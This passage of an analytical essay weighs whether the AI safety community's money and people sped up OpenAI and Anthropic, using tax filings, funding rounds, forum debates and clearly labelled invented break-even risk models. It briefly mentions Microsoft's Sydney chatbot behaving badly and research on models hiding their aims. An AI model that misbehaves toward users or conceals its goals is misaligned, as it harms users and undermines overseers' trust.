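| Donations in 2017, 2018 and 2019 | $116.7 million | 26% |
| Musk's donations, by his own account | about $38 million | 79% |

While OpenAI depended on donations, Open Philanthropy's grant supplied about a quarter of them. The rows for 2017 to 2019 and for Musk are the most useful for judging the grant's effect at the time, because Microsoft's money came two years after the grant and went to a company that could offer a return.

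The grant's three instalments made up 30% of donations to OpenAI in 2017, 20% in 2018 and 30% in 2019, based on the yearly totals in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The 2019 figure is uncertain because TechCrunch also dates a $30 million gift from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to that year. That gift and the 2019 instalment together exceed the $33.6 million in donations in that year's filing, so OpenAI probably recorded part of one of them in another year.

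At the end of 2017, OpenAI's assets exceeded its debts by only $7.1 million, about three months' spending. Without that year's instalment, and with everything else unchanged, it would have owed $2.9 million more than it owned. A year later the shortfall would have been almost $18 million. Its cloud computing bill for 2018 was $30.6 million, slightly more than the entire grant.

Altman gave a similar account at the 2026 trial, saying OpenAI ran "on a shoestring" after Musk suspended his donations in 2017, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half. This account suited Altman's side in a case that Musk had brought, but the tax filings support it.

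### Could OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would have been built without the grant. In an online discussion in 2023, he wrote that he had looked back at messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, and that the chance of OpenAI not starting up without the grant was effectively zero. He thought OpenAI would most likely have set up its for-profit company and raised money from investors sooner, and that the other early donors might have given more. He hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating", a remark TechCrunch later quoted.

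He is right about the founding, but his argument about money relies partly on the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders pledged. He suggested that OpenAI could have drawn on those pledges, but two months later TechCrunch showed that little of the money had arrived.

Musk's withdrawal is a better test, because OpenAI actually lost its biggest donor. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld funds. In early 2018 OpenAI announced that it was broadening its "base of funders". Excluding Open Philanthropy's instalments, donations rose from about $23 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2018. If OpenAI could replace Musk, it could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year.

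OpenAI missed its 2018 fundraising target by $50 million, so it still needed donations. Some of the replacement money also came from people close to the safety community, including Jaan Tallinn. His donation supports Kahn's description of him as an early backer over Semafor's report that he never donated. The Verge also lists Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, as a major donor. The community's share of OpenAI's early funding was therefore larger than the grant alone, but nobody has published enough to calculate by how much.

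Another participant in the discussion objected that Moskovitz was treating research as too predictable. They compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive model:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of draws

Suppose each million dollars donated to OpenAI gave it an independent 1% chance of success. The $133 million it received would then give it a 73.7% chance of succeeding. Without the $30 million grant, the chance would be 64.5%, about nine points lower. If OpenAI had received $1 billion, losing the grant would have made almost no difference. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that the grant's estimated effect depends on the total it is compared with.

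Moskovitz called it a bad analogy. As a director of Vicarious, a pure research lab, he had seen it raise round after round of funding because someone liked its story and it had passed some modest milestones. He also argued that OpenAI would have needed only a model good enough to raise another $30 million, not $1 billion.

A few investors were willing to take that sort of risk. Reid Hoffman's foundation put $50 million into the for-profit venture in 2018. Vinod Khosla's venture firm invested another $50 million, twice its largest previous initial investment, at a valuation of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Khosla sent his own investors an apology, admitting "how foolhardy this looks".

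OpenAI's leaders had also started looking beyond donations within months of the grant. By early 2017 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars. That autumn they and Musk discussed creating a for-profit arm or working with an existing company, and Musk later proposed a merger with Tesla. A tighter budget would have given them another reason to decide quickly how to raise the money.

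The spending figures give a rough limit on how long losing the grant could have delayed OpenAI. The 2017 instalment paid for about four months of its work and the 2018 instalment for a little over two. The third came in the year Microsoft invested, when OpenAI needed it least. Without the grant, OpenAI might therefore have lost about six months of work or had to seek investors about six months earlier. Or it could have spent a quarter less over 2017 and 2018.

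There is a moderately strong case that the grant affected OpenAI's timing, but only a weak one that OpenAI would have failed without it. Unredacted donor lists would show how much OpenAI depended on a few donors, and its cash forecasts from 2017 would show when it expected to run out of money. Moskovitz could also help by publishing the messages he reread. Testimony from Reid Hoffman about how much more he was prepared to give would probably help most.

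### Did OpenAI need the community's researchers?

OpenAI could hire leading machine learning researchers before Open Philanthropy was involved. In 2016 it paid Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow about $800,000. People with their skills had plenty of offers, and OpenAI did not need the safety community's approval to compete for them.

Researchers who worried about AI risk still became important at OpenAI. Dario Amodei was a research director by 2018 and led the work on GPT-3. Without him, OpenAI might have been slower to train such a large model, although Sutskever and others also believed in using far more computing power. Amodei already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced its grant, so the grant did not bring him there.

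One defender of the grant guessed that people with effective altruist or similar motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The same person thought that the money had made a tiny difference by comparison, and that most of these people would have worked there without the grant. The community probably affected OpenAI more through its people than through the $30 million, but nobody knows how many of them joined or stayed because of Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Interviews with staff hired between 2017 and 2020 could help to estimate this, particularly interviews with those who had turned down other offers.

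### How much of Anthropic's first money came from the community?

FTX supplied $500 million, or 71%, of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Series A investors supplied 18%, and the other Series B investors supplied 11%.

People motivated by safety supplied more than 71% of this money if Bankman-Fried counts as one of them, and less than 29% if he does not. The 29% that did not come from him included money from Eric Schmidt and others with no declared safety motive. Anthropic has not published what each person invested, so these estimates can't be narrowed.

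Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) gives a larger total of $1.1 billion, raised from billionaires before the May 2023 Series C. The two announced rounds add up to less than that, so Forbes may be including money that arrived later. With Forbes' total, FTX's share would be lower, but still 45%.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, and that the first two rounds were only 0.5% of that. But the later investors were buying into a company with products and customers, which the early money had helped to create.

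### What did commercial investors offer?

Venture capital firms offered Anthropic very little in 2021. Anj Midha, an early investor, introduced the founders to 22 firms, and 21 declined. Most of them asked what GPT-3 was, according to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, a summary of an interview Midha gave in 2026. The founders had hoped to raise $500 million and lowered their target to about $100 million.

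The summary is unreliable on details. It connects Amazon's $4 billion with this first round, although Amazon did not invest until 2023. Midha also benefits from the claim that almost everyone else missed the opportunity. But 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), the podcast's own page, repeats the claim about the 22 firms, and Daniela Amodei similarly told Forbes that investors did not see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing" at the time.

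This weakens Tallinn's argument about displacing indifferent investors, because few of them wanted Anthropic's shares in 2021. Schmidt and Midha were among those few. They could perhaps have filled part of the Series A, but it is much harder to name anyone who would have replaced FTX.

No rival offer for the Series B seems to be public. Suppose a venture capitalist had agreed to invest the same $500 million as FTX, but only at the much lower Series A price:

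$500 million ÷ $2.57 ≈ 195 million shares

Anthropic had about 277 million shares before the Series B, so this investor would have owned about 41% of the company, three times what FTX got. The investor probably also wouldn't have accepted non-voting shares. The founders might well have refused those terms and raised less money.

Forbes reports that even after ChatGPT's success in late 2022, most venture capitalists thought Anthropic was too far behind to justify the billions it would need. Spark Capital's Yasmin Razavi disagreed and led the Series C at a valuation of $5 billion, only about a third more than the valuation implied by FTX's purchase. Razavi called the investment, the largest in Spark's history, "a big leap of faith" but noted that "this was the team that built GPT-3".

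Her reason suggests that Spark might have invested even if Anthropic had achieved less by 2023, since the founders had built GPT-3 before they raised any money for Anthropic. Fortune (2023) reported that by September 2023 the company had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. The early backers therefore mattered most in the 19 months between FTX's purchase and the Series C.

Anthropic could probably have survived those months without FTX. Its roughly 40 employees would have cost $22 million a year at $550,000 each, the salary one of Carlsmith's readers mentioned, so the Series A could have paid them for more than five years. But the Series A could not also have paid for enough computing power to keep up with OpenAI. According to Forbes, even $1.1 billion was enough only for an early version of Claude, not to train it fully to compete with ChatGPT.

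### Would the founders have started a lab anyway?

Anthropic's founders would very probably have started something without this support. Amodei was already leaving OpenAI when Tallinn contacted him, and when investors refused to give the founders $500 million, they went ahead with a quarter of that amount.

Without the Series A, Anthropic's founders could have started with a smaller group or joined an existing lab. Anthropic said in its first funding announcement that the team had worked on GPT-3, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with more data and computing power) and methods for learning from human feedback. Google or another large company would surely have wanted to hire them. Their research might have continued there at a similar pace, without adding another independent company to the race.

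Early employees would have been harder to replace. Those from the safety community would have had less reason to join an unknown start-up that did not share their concerns. With about 40 people, Anthropic did not need many recruits, but it did need a group of skilled researchers who trusted its founders. An ordinary start-up could also have hired good engineers in 2021, but it would have had to compete with OpenAI and Google mainly on pay.

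Several of Anthropic's founders belonged to the safety community, so the useful comparison is with an Anthropic that had the same founders but not the community's money or recruits. It would probably have begun as a smaller research lab. It might have reached the frontier a year or more later, after ChatGPT had attracted commercial investors, or sold itself to a larger company first, as DeepMind did.

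The case that this support made a difference is therefore much stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. It is strongest for Anthropic's early staff and for FTX's $500 million, if Bankman-Fried counts as part of the community. It is weaker for the Series A, because a few other rich people could have provided that sum. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing how much each early investor invested and any offers it rejected in 2021 and 2022. The 22 venture firms could confirm what they were asked for and what terms they might have accepted. The founders could say what they planned to do if nobody gave them the money.

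## Did the support do more good than harm?

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the safety community's support for frontier labs did more good than harm. People have tried to add up the effects in forum debates, interviews and one researcher's account of his own work. Their estimates of how much the community sped up AI range from a few days to three years, partly because they count different things. Whether the OpenAI grant did more good than harm depends mainly on what the board seat achieved. The answer for the Anthropic investments depends more on how much a new frontier lab sped up the race and how useful the lost time would have been.

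### The EA Forum discussion of 2023

In *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (July 2023), Remmelt Ellen asked effective altruists what would have happened without the community's money. He listed Jaan Tallinn's early stake in DeepMind, the OpenAI grant and the investments in Anthropic. He also mentioned indirect help, such as the MIRI conference where DeepMind's founders pitched Peter Thiel, their biggest early investor, but suggested starting with the money because people could verify it.

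Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He argued that the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and that the company now paid more attention to alignment. The main harm he could imagine was that the grant had encouraged effective altruists to work at OpenAI. He did not think their work on more powerful models was good in itself, but he guessed that encouraging them had still turned out well because their influence and safety research made up for that work.

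Nick Laing objected that Greenblatt had left out the most important possible harm, a faster race. Laing thought even a 0.001% contribution to it might make the grant harmful overall. Greenblatt answered that he would gladly accept a 0.001% faster race in return for OpenAI being 5% more focused on alignment. Laing liked the argument, but his instinct was that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit of the extra focus. He added that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

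If powerful AI was ten years away, a 0.001% speed-up would bring it forward by less than an hour, and a 0.1% speed-up by just under four days. Greenblatt thought the real effect was far larger than 0.001%. He also guessed that EA-minded staff at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. If the grant caused even 5% of an 18-month speed-up, it brought powerful AI forward by almost a month. The 5% was only an example, and nobody in Remmelt's thread proposed a way to measure the grant's actual share. The nearest thing to a measurement was OpenAI's new promise of computing power for alignment, which the company did not keep.

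Using the board seat could also do harm. When the directors fired Sam Altman that November, one forum member thought there was a substantial chance that the decision would turn out to be a major mistake, and some chance that it would be one of the best ever made.

### Christiano's accounting of his own work

Paul Christiano (2023) attempted a more careful accounting in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, though only of his own research. He defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The robot back flip that Holden Karnofsky praised in 2017 was an early result.

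On the benefit side, Christiano argued that researchers have to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need much of the same machinery. He admitted to one large miscalculation, having expected those methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He found it the most compelling argument against his impact that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas that suited small models.

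On the other side, he "wildly" guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought this was much too low. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano replied that people were amazed by ChatGPT mainly because they had not noticed how good language models had become, and that GPT-4 would soon have shown them anyway. The two came closer once Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of total investment in 2023, which made $10 billion an increase of only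 2 to 5%. They still disagreed about the time lost:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Greenblatt | Everyone with EA motives at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |

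Habryka's figure is higher because he thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does, and because ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. Others blamed its behavior on poor training data, and nobody in the debate knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

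Christiano has an obvious interest in the result, but he knew the work better than any outsider, and he published numbers that others could dispute. His figure for RLHF does not apply to the labs as a whole. He told Habryka that the strongest case against people like him was that they had helped to train language models at all, and the support for OpenAI and Anthropic paid for that work.

### Wider estimates from 2025 and 2026

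More recent attempts cover the whole field of AI safety and are less precise. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that a safety project would do good. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, thought the odds were "worse than 51/49" for someone trying to improve the very long-run future. For example, good alignment research might make people overconfident or help the wrong group of humans seize power.

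Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the odds improve when many people try different things. If each of the 1,100 people in the field has a 51% chance of doing some good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, and their results are independent, the field has about a 74% chance of doing more good than harm. With 10,000 people, the chance would be about 98%.

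This is much less reassuring about the labs. A few donors made a few large decisions, and most of those decisions relied on the theory that careful people at the frontier would make AI safer, so they all fail if that theory is wrong.

In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) gives a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but says this estimate could easily change. The possible harms on the list include bad regulation, a false sense of security and faster AI progress. Schmied calls the community's part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the most infamous example of safety efforts speeding up AI progress. In a reply, Geoffrey Miller calls safetywashing the most serious item and accuses Anthropic of recruiting naive young effective altruists for work that is little more than "corporate virtue-signaling".

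### The ledger

Nobody seems to have published a full account of the support for labs. The table lists what one would have to include.

| Effect | What would measure it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm:** faster development | Months by which powerful AI arrives earlier than it would have without the support | Fair on whether it happened, poor on its size |
| **Harm:** public approval | An experiment that tells some job seekers and lawmakers about the community's support and compares their trust in a lab with other people's | Poor; one small poll about a job board and personal accounts |
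| **Harm:** lost independence | Criticism from people with and without ties to labs, including drafts they softened | Poor, because outsiders see only what people publish |
| **Good:** safety research | Which methods other labs use, and how much later someone else would have invented them | Good on the methods, poor on the delay |
| **Good:** influence on law | Changes to bills that records trace to a lab | Fair for public positions, poor for private lobbying |
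| **Good:** influence on rivals | When rivals adopted a practice, and testimony about why | Poor |
| **Good:** money for charity | Money paid out, minus what the donors would have given anyway | Good on the number of shares promised, poor on results |

How much the support sped up AI progress depends on how other labs react. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his fears left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. Wiblin suggested that this might have been less true around 2019, when there were few serious labs and their leaders worried more about risk. Karnofsky agreed that people like him could have caused a bigger slowdown ten years earlier, though he thought it would still have been moderate. That concession matters because Open Philanthropy made its grant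 in 2017 and Anthropic's first investors bought their shares in 2021.

Karnofsky also denied that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and said he would have "egg on my face" if the other developers secretly wished to slow down. Some people at rival labs have since said openly that they do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone. Signing a statement is much easier than delaying a model, so this does not prove that their companies would have stopped. But the statement makes it more likely that labs push one another to go faster. If they do, a new lab speeds up the others as well as doing its own research.

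Some supporters answer that others would soon have built the same systems anyway. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that this excuse is too weak for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that such a person should need much stronger evidence before speeding up AI. That is a sensible rule for making a decision in advance, but it does not help estimate how much a past decision sped things up, because that depends heavily on what others would have done.

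The best-known complaint about approval and independence is an analogy in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which imagines oil companies and environmental activists as two beloved parts of one community, going to the same parties. The comparison makes the ties between AI labs and safety advocates look strange, but it isn't evidence of how many critics kept quiet because of those ties. Carlsmith recognised that joining Anthropic might lead people to trust the company too much, and he published his doubts partly to show them how limited his endorsement was. That warning doesn't reach people who hear only that another respected researcher has joined Anthropic.

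As with speed, the effect on safety research depends on who else would have done the work. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* argues that AI companies would have studied the inner workings of their models without any safety movement, because customers do not want a "black box". This is plausible for research that makes a product more reliable, but less convincing for research on whether a model is hiding its aims, because few customers would pay to solve a problem they have never noticed.

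The evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals is suggestive at best. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published policies resembling Anthropic's RSP within about eight months of its first version, as one would expect in a race to the top. But governments were asking labs for such policies at the time, which may also explain them. If rivals did copy Anthropic's strict policy, they may also copy the looser one it adopted in 2026. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that under the looser policy, Anthropic will not pause if a competitor has released a comparable or better model.

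Charity is the hardest entry to compare with the others because it is measured in dollars rather than risk. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, one percentage point of extinction risk equals roughly 80 million expected deaths. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, $100 billion would save 20 million people, as many as removing a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk. No charity could keep its costs that low while spending so much, so the true figure would be smaller. Anyone who also counts future generations would give the money far less weight.

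### A break-even model

A simple model shows how the two largest entries, speed and safety research, trade off. **All the numbers that follow for m, r, s and the community's shares are invented.** Suppose the support brings advanced AI forward by m months, each of those months adds r percentage points of catastrophic risk, and the safety work gained removes s points:

change in risk = m × r − s

The support helps only if s is greater than m × r. If r is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the two sides are equal when m is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 months.

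| Months earlier (m) | Risk added (m × r) | Risk removed (s) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points lower |
| 3 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points lower |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | None |
| 8 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points higher |
| 12 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points higher |

At this value of r, Christiano's few days would add little more than 0.01 points, so even a small contribution to safety would justify his work. Habryka's 16 weeks would add almost 0.4 points.

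The model so far gives the community all the credit and all the blame. Other people also built the labs, so suppose m and s describe the labs' total effects, and the community is responsible for a share a of the speed-up and a share b of the safety work:

community's effect on risk = a × m × r − b × s

If the shares are equal, they change the size of the community's effect but not whether it is good or bad. If they differ, the break-even point moves:

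| Share of the speed-up (a) | Share of the safety work (b) | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5 months |
| 10% | 40% | 20 months |
| 40% | 10% | 1.25 months |

In a LessWrong debate about efforts to build the safety field, one participant argued that anyone who blames those efforts for the existence of the labs must count their benefits just as broadly. That rule is fair, but it does not make the support's share of the harm (a) equal to its share of the benefit (b). A defender can argue that b is larger because other companies would soon have built large language models anyway, while few would have paid for alignment research. A critic can argue that a is larger because early backers were essential to creating another competitor, while customers and later investors paid for most of that company's safety work.

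### The model applied to the OpenAI grant

For the grant, m is probably small. Losing the money might have delayed OpenAI by about six months, but other labs would have continued, so the delay to advanced AI would have been shorter. The table uses half a month and two months for m, and the higher figure allows for people who joined OpenAI because of the grant. The table keeps r at 0.1, and m and s now cover only what the grant caused.

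| | The seat achieved little (s = 0.02) | The seat made OpenAI lastingly safer (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month earlier | 0.03 points higher | 0.45 points lower |
| Two months earlier | 0.18 points higher | 0.3 points lower |

The sign of the net effect here depends on s, whichever figure for m is right. Greenblatt and Laing argued mostly about speed, but better information about Karnofsky's years on the board would do more to settle this case. The range for s is wide because little of what he did there is public. The value of s could even be negative if the failed dismissal of Altman left OpenAI with a board less concerned about safety than it would otherwise have had. If the grant slowed OpenAI down, as Dustin Moskovitz hopes, m would be negative, and the grant would have helped even if the seat achieved nothing.

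### The model applied to the Anthropic investments

Anthropic's early investors helped to create a new frontier lab, so both effects could be much larger. If Karnofsky is right that the other developers would have raced anyway, m might be only a month. It might be a year if Anthropic pushed its rivals to move faster, as Shaya Zarkesh believes it did. A LessWrong commenter made a similar argument in 2023, saying that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer. With r again at 0.1:

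| | Modest safety gain (s = 0.3) | Large safety gain (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One month earlier | 0.2 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| Twelve months earlier | 0.9 points higher | 0.3 points higher |

This time the sign depends on m. Even the lower figure for s is well above zero, because many critics accept that Anthropic does useful safety research. People whose values for s fall outside the range would reach a different answer. Someone who values Anthropic's safety work at more than 1.2 points would approve of the investments even if they brought AI forward by a year, while a person who thinks today's methods cannot solve alignment would put s close to zero and object to a speed-up of even one month.

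The value of r matters as much as m because the model multiplies them. Christiano thought that holding AI back leads to faster and more abrupt progress later, which cancels most of the benefit of the delay. If it cancels 80%, r falls from 0.1 to 0.02, a year's speed-up adds only 0.24 points, and all four results in the table become favourable. If r is 0.4, even a one-month speed-up does more harm than a modest safety gain can offset.

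Karnofsky's view also implies a low r for the early years. He told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown 10 or 20 years ago would have been worth less per month, because people were not doing much with the time. He is right if the safety field grows mainly in response to progress in AI, since slower progress would then have meant a smaller field. If the field grows steadily regardless of progress in AI, a one-month delay at any date gives a larger and more experienced group of researchers an extra month before powerful AI arrives. The estimated growth from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 fits both explanations.

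In the same interview, Karnofsky said he would like AI to slow down now. The early investors funded a company that is still speeding up AI in 2026, so at least some of the months lost to that speedup fall in the period when he thinks time is most valuable.
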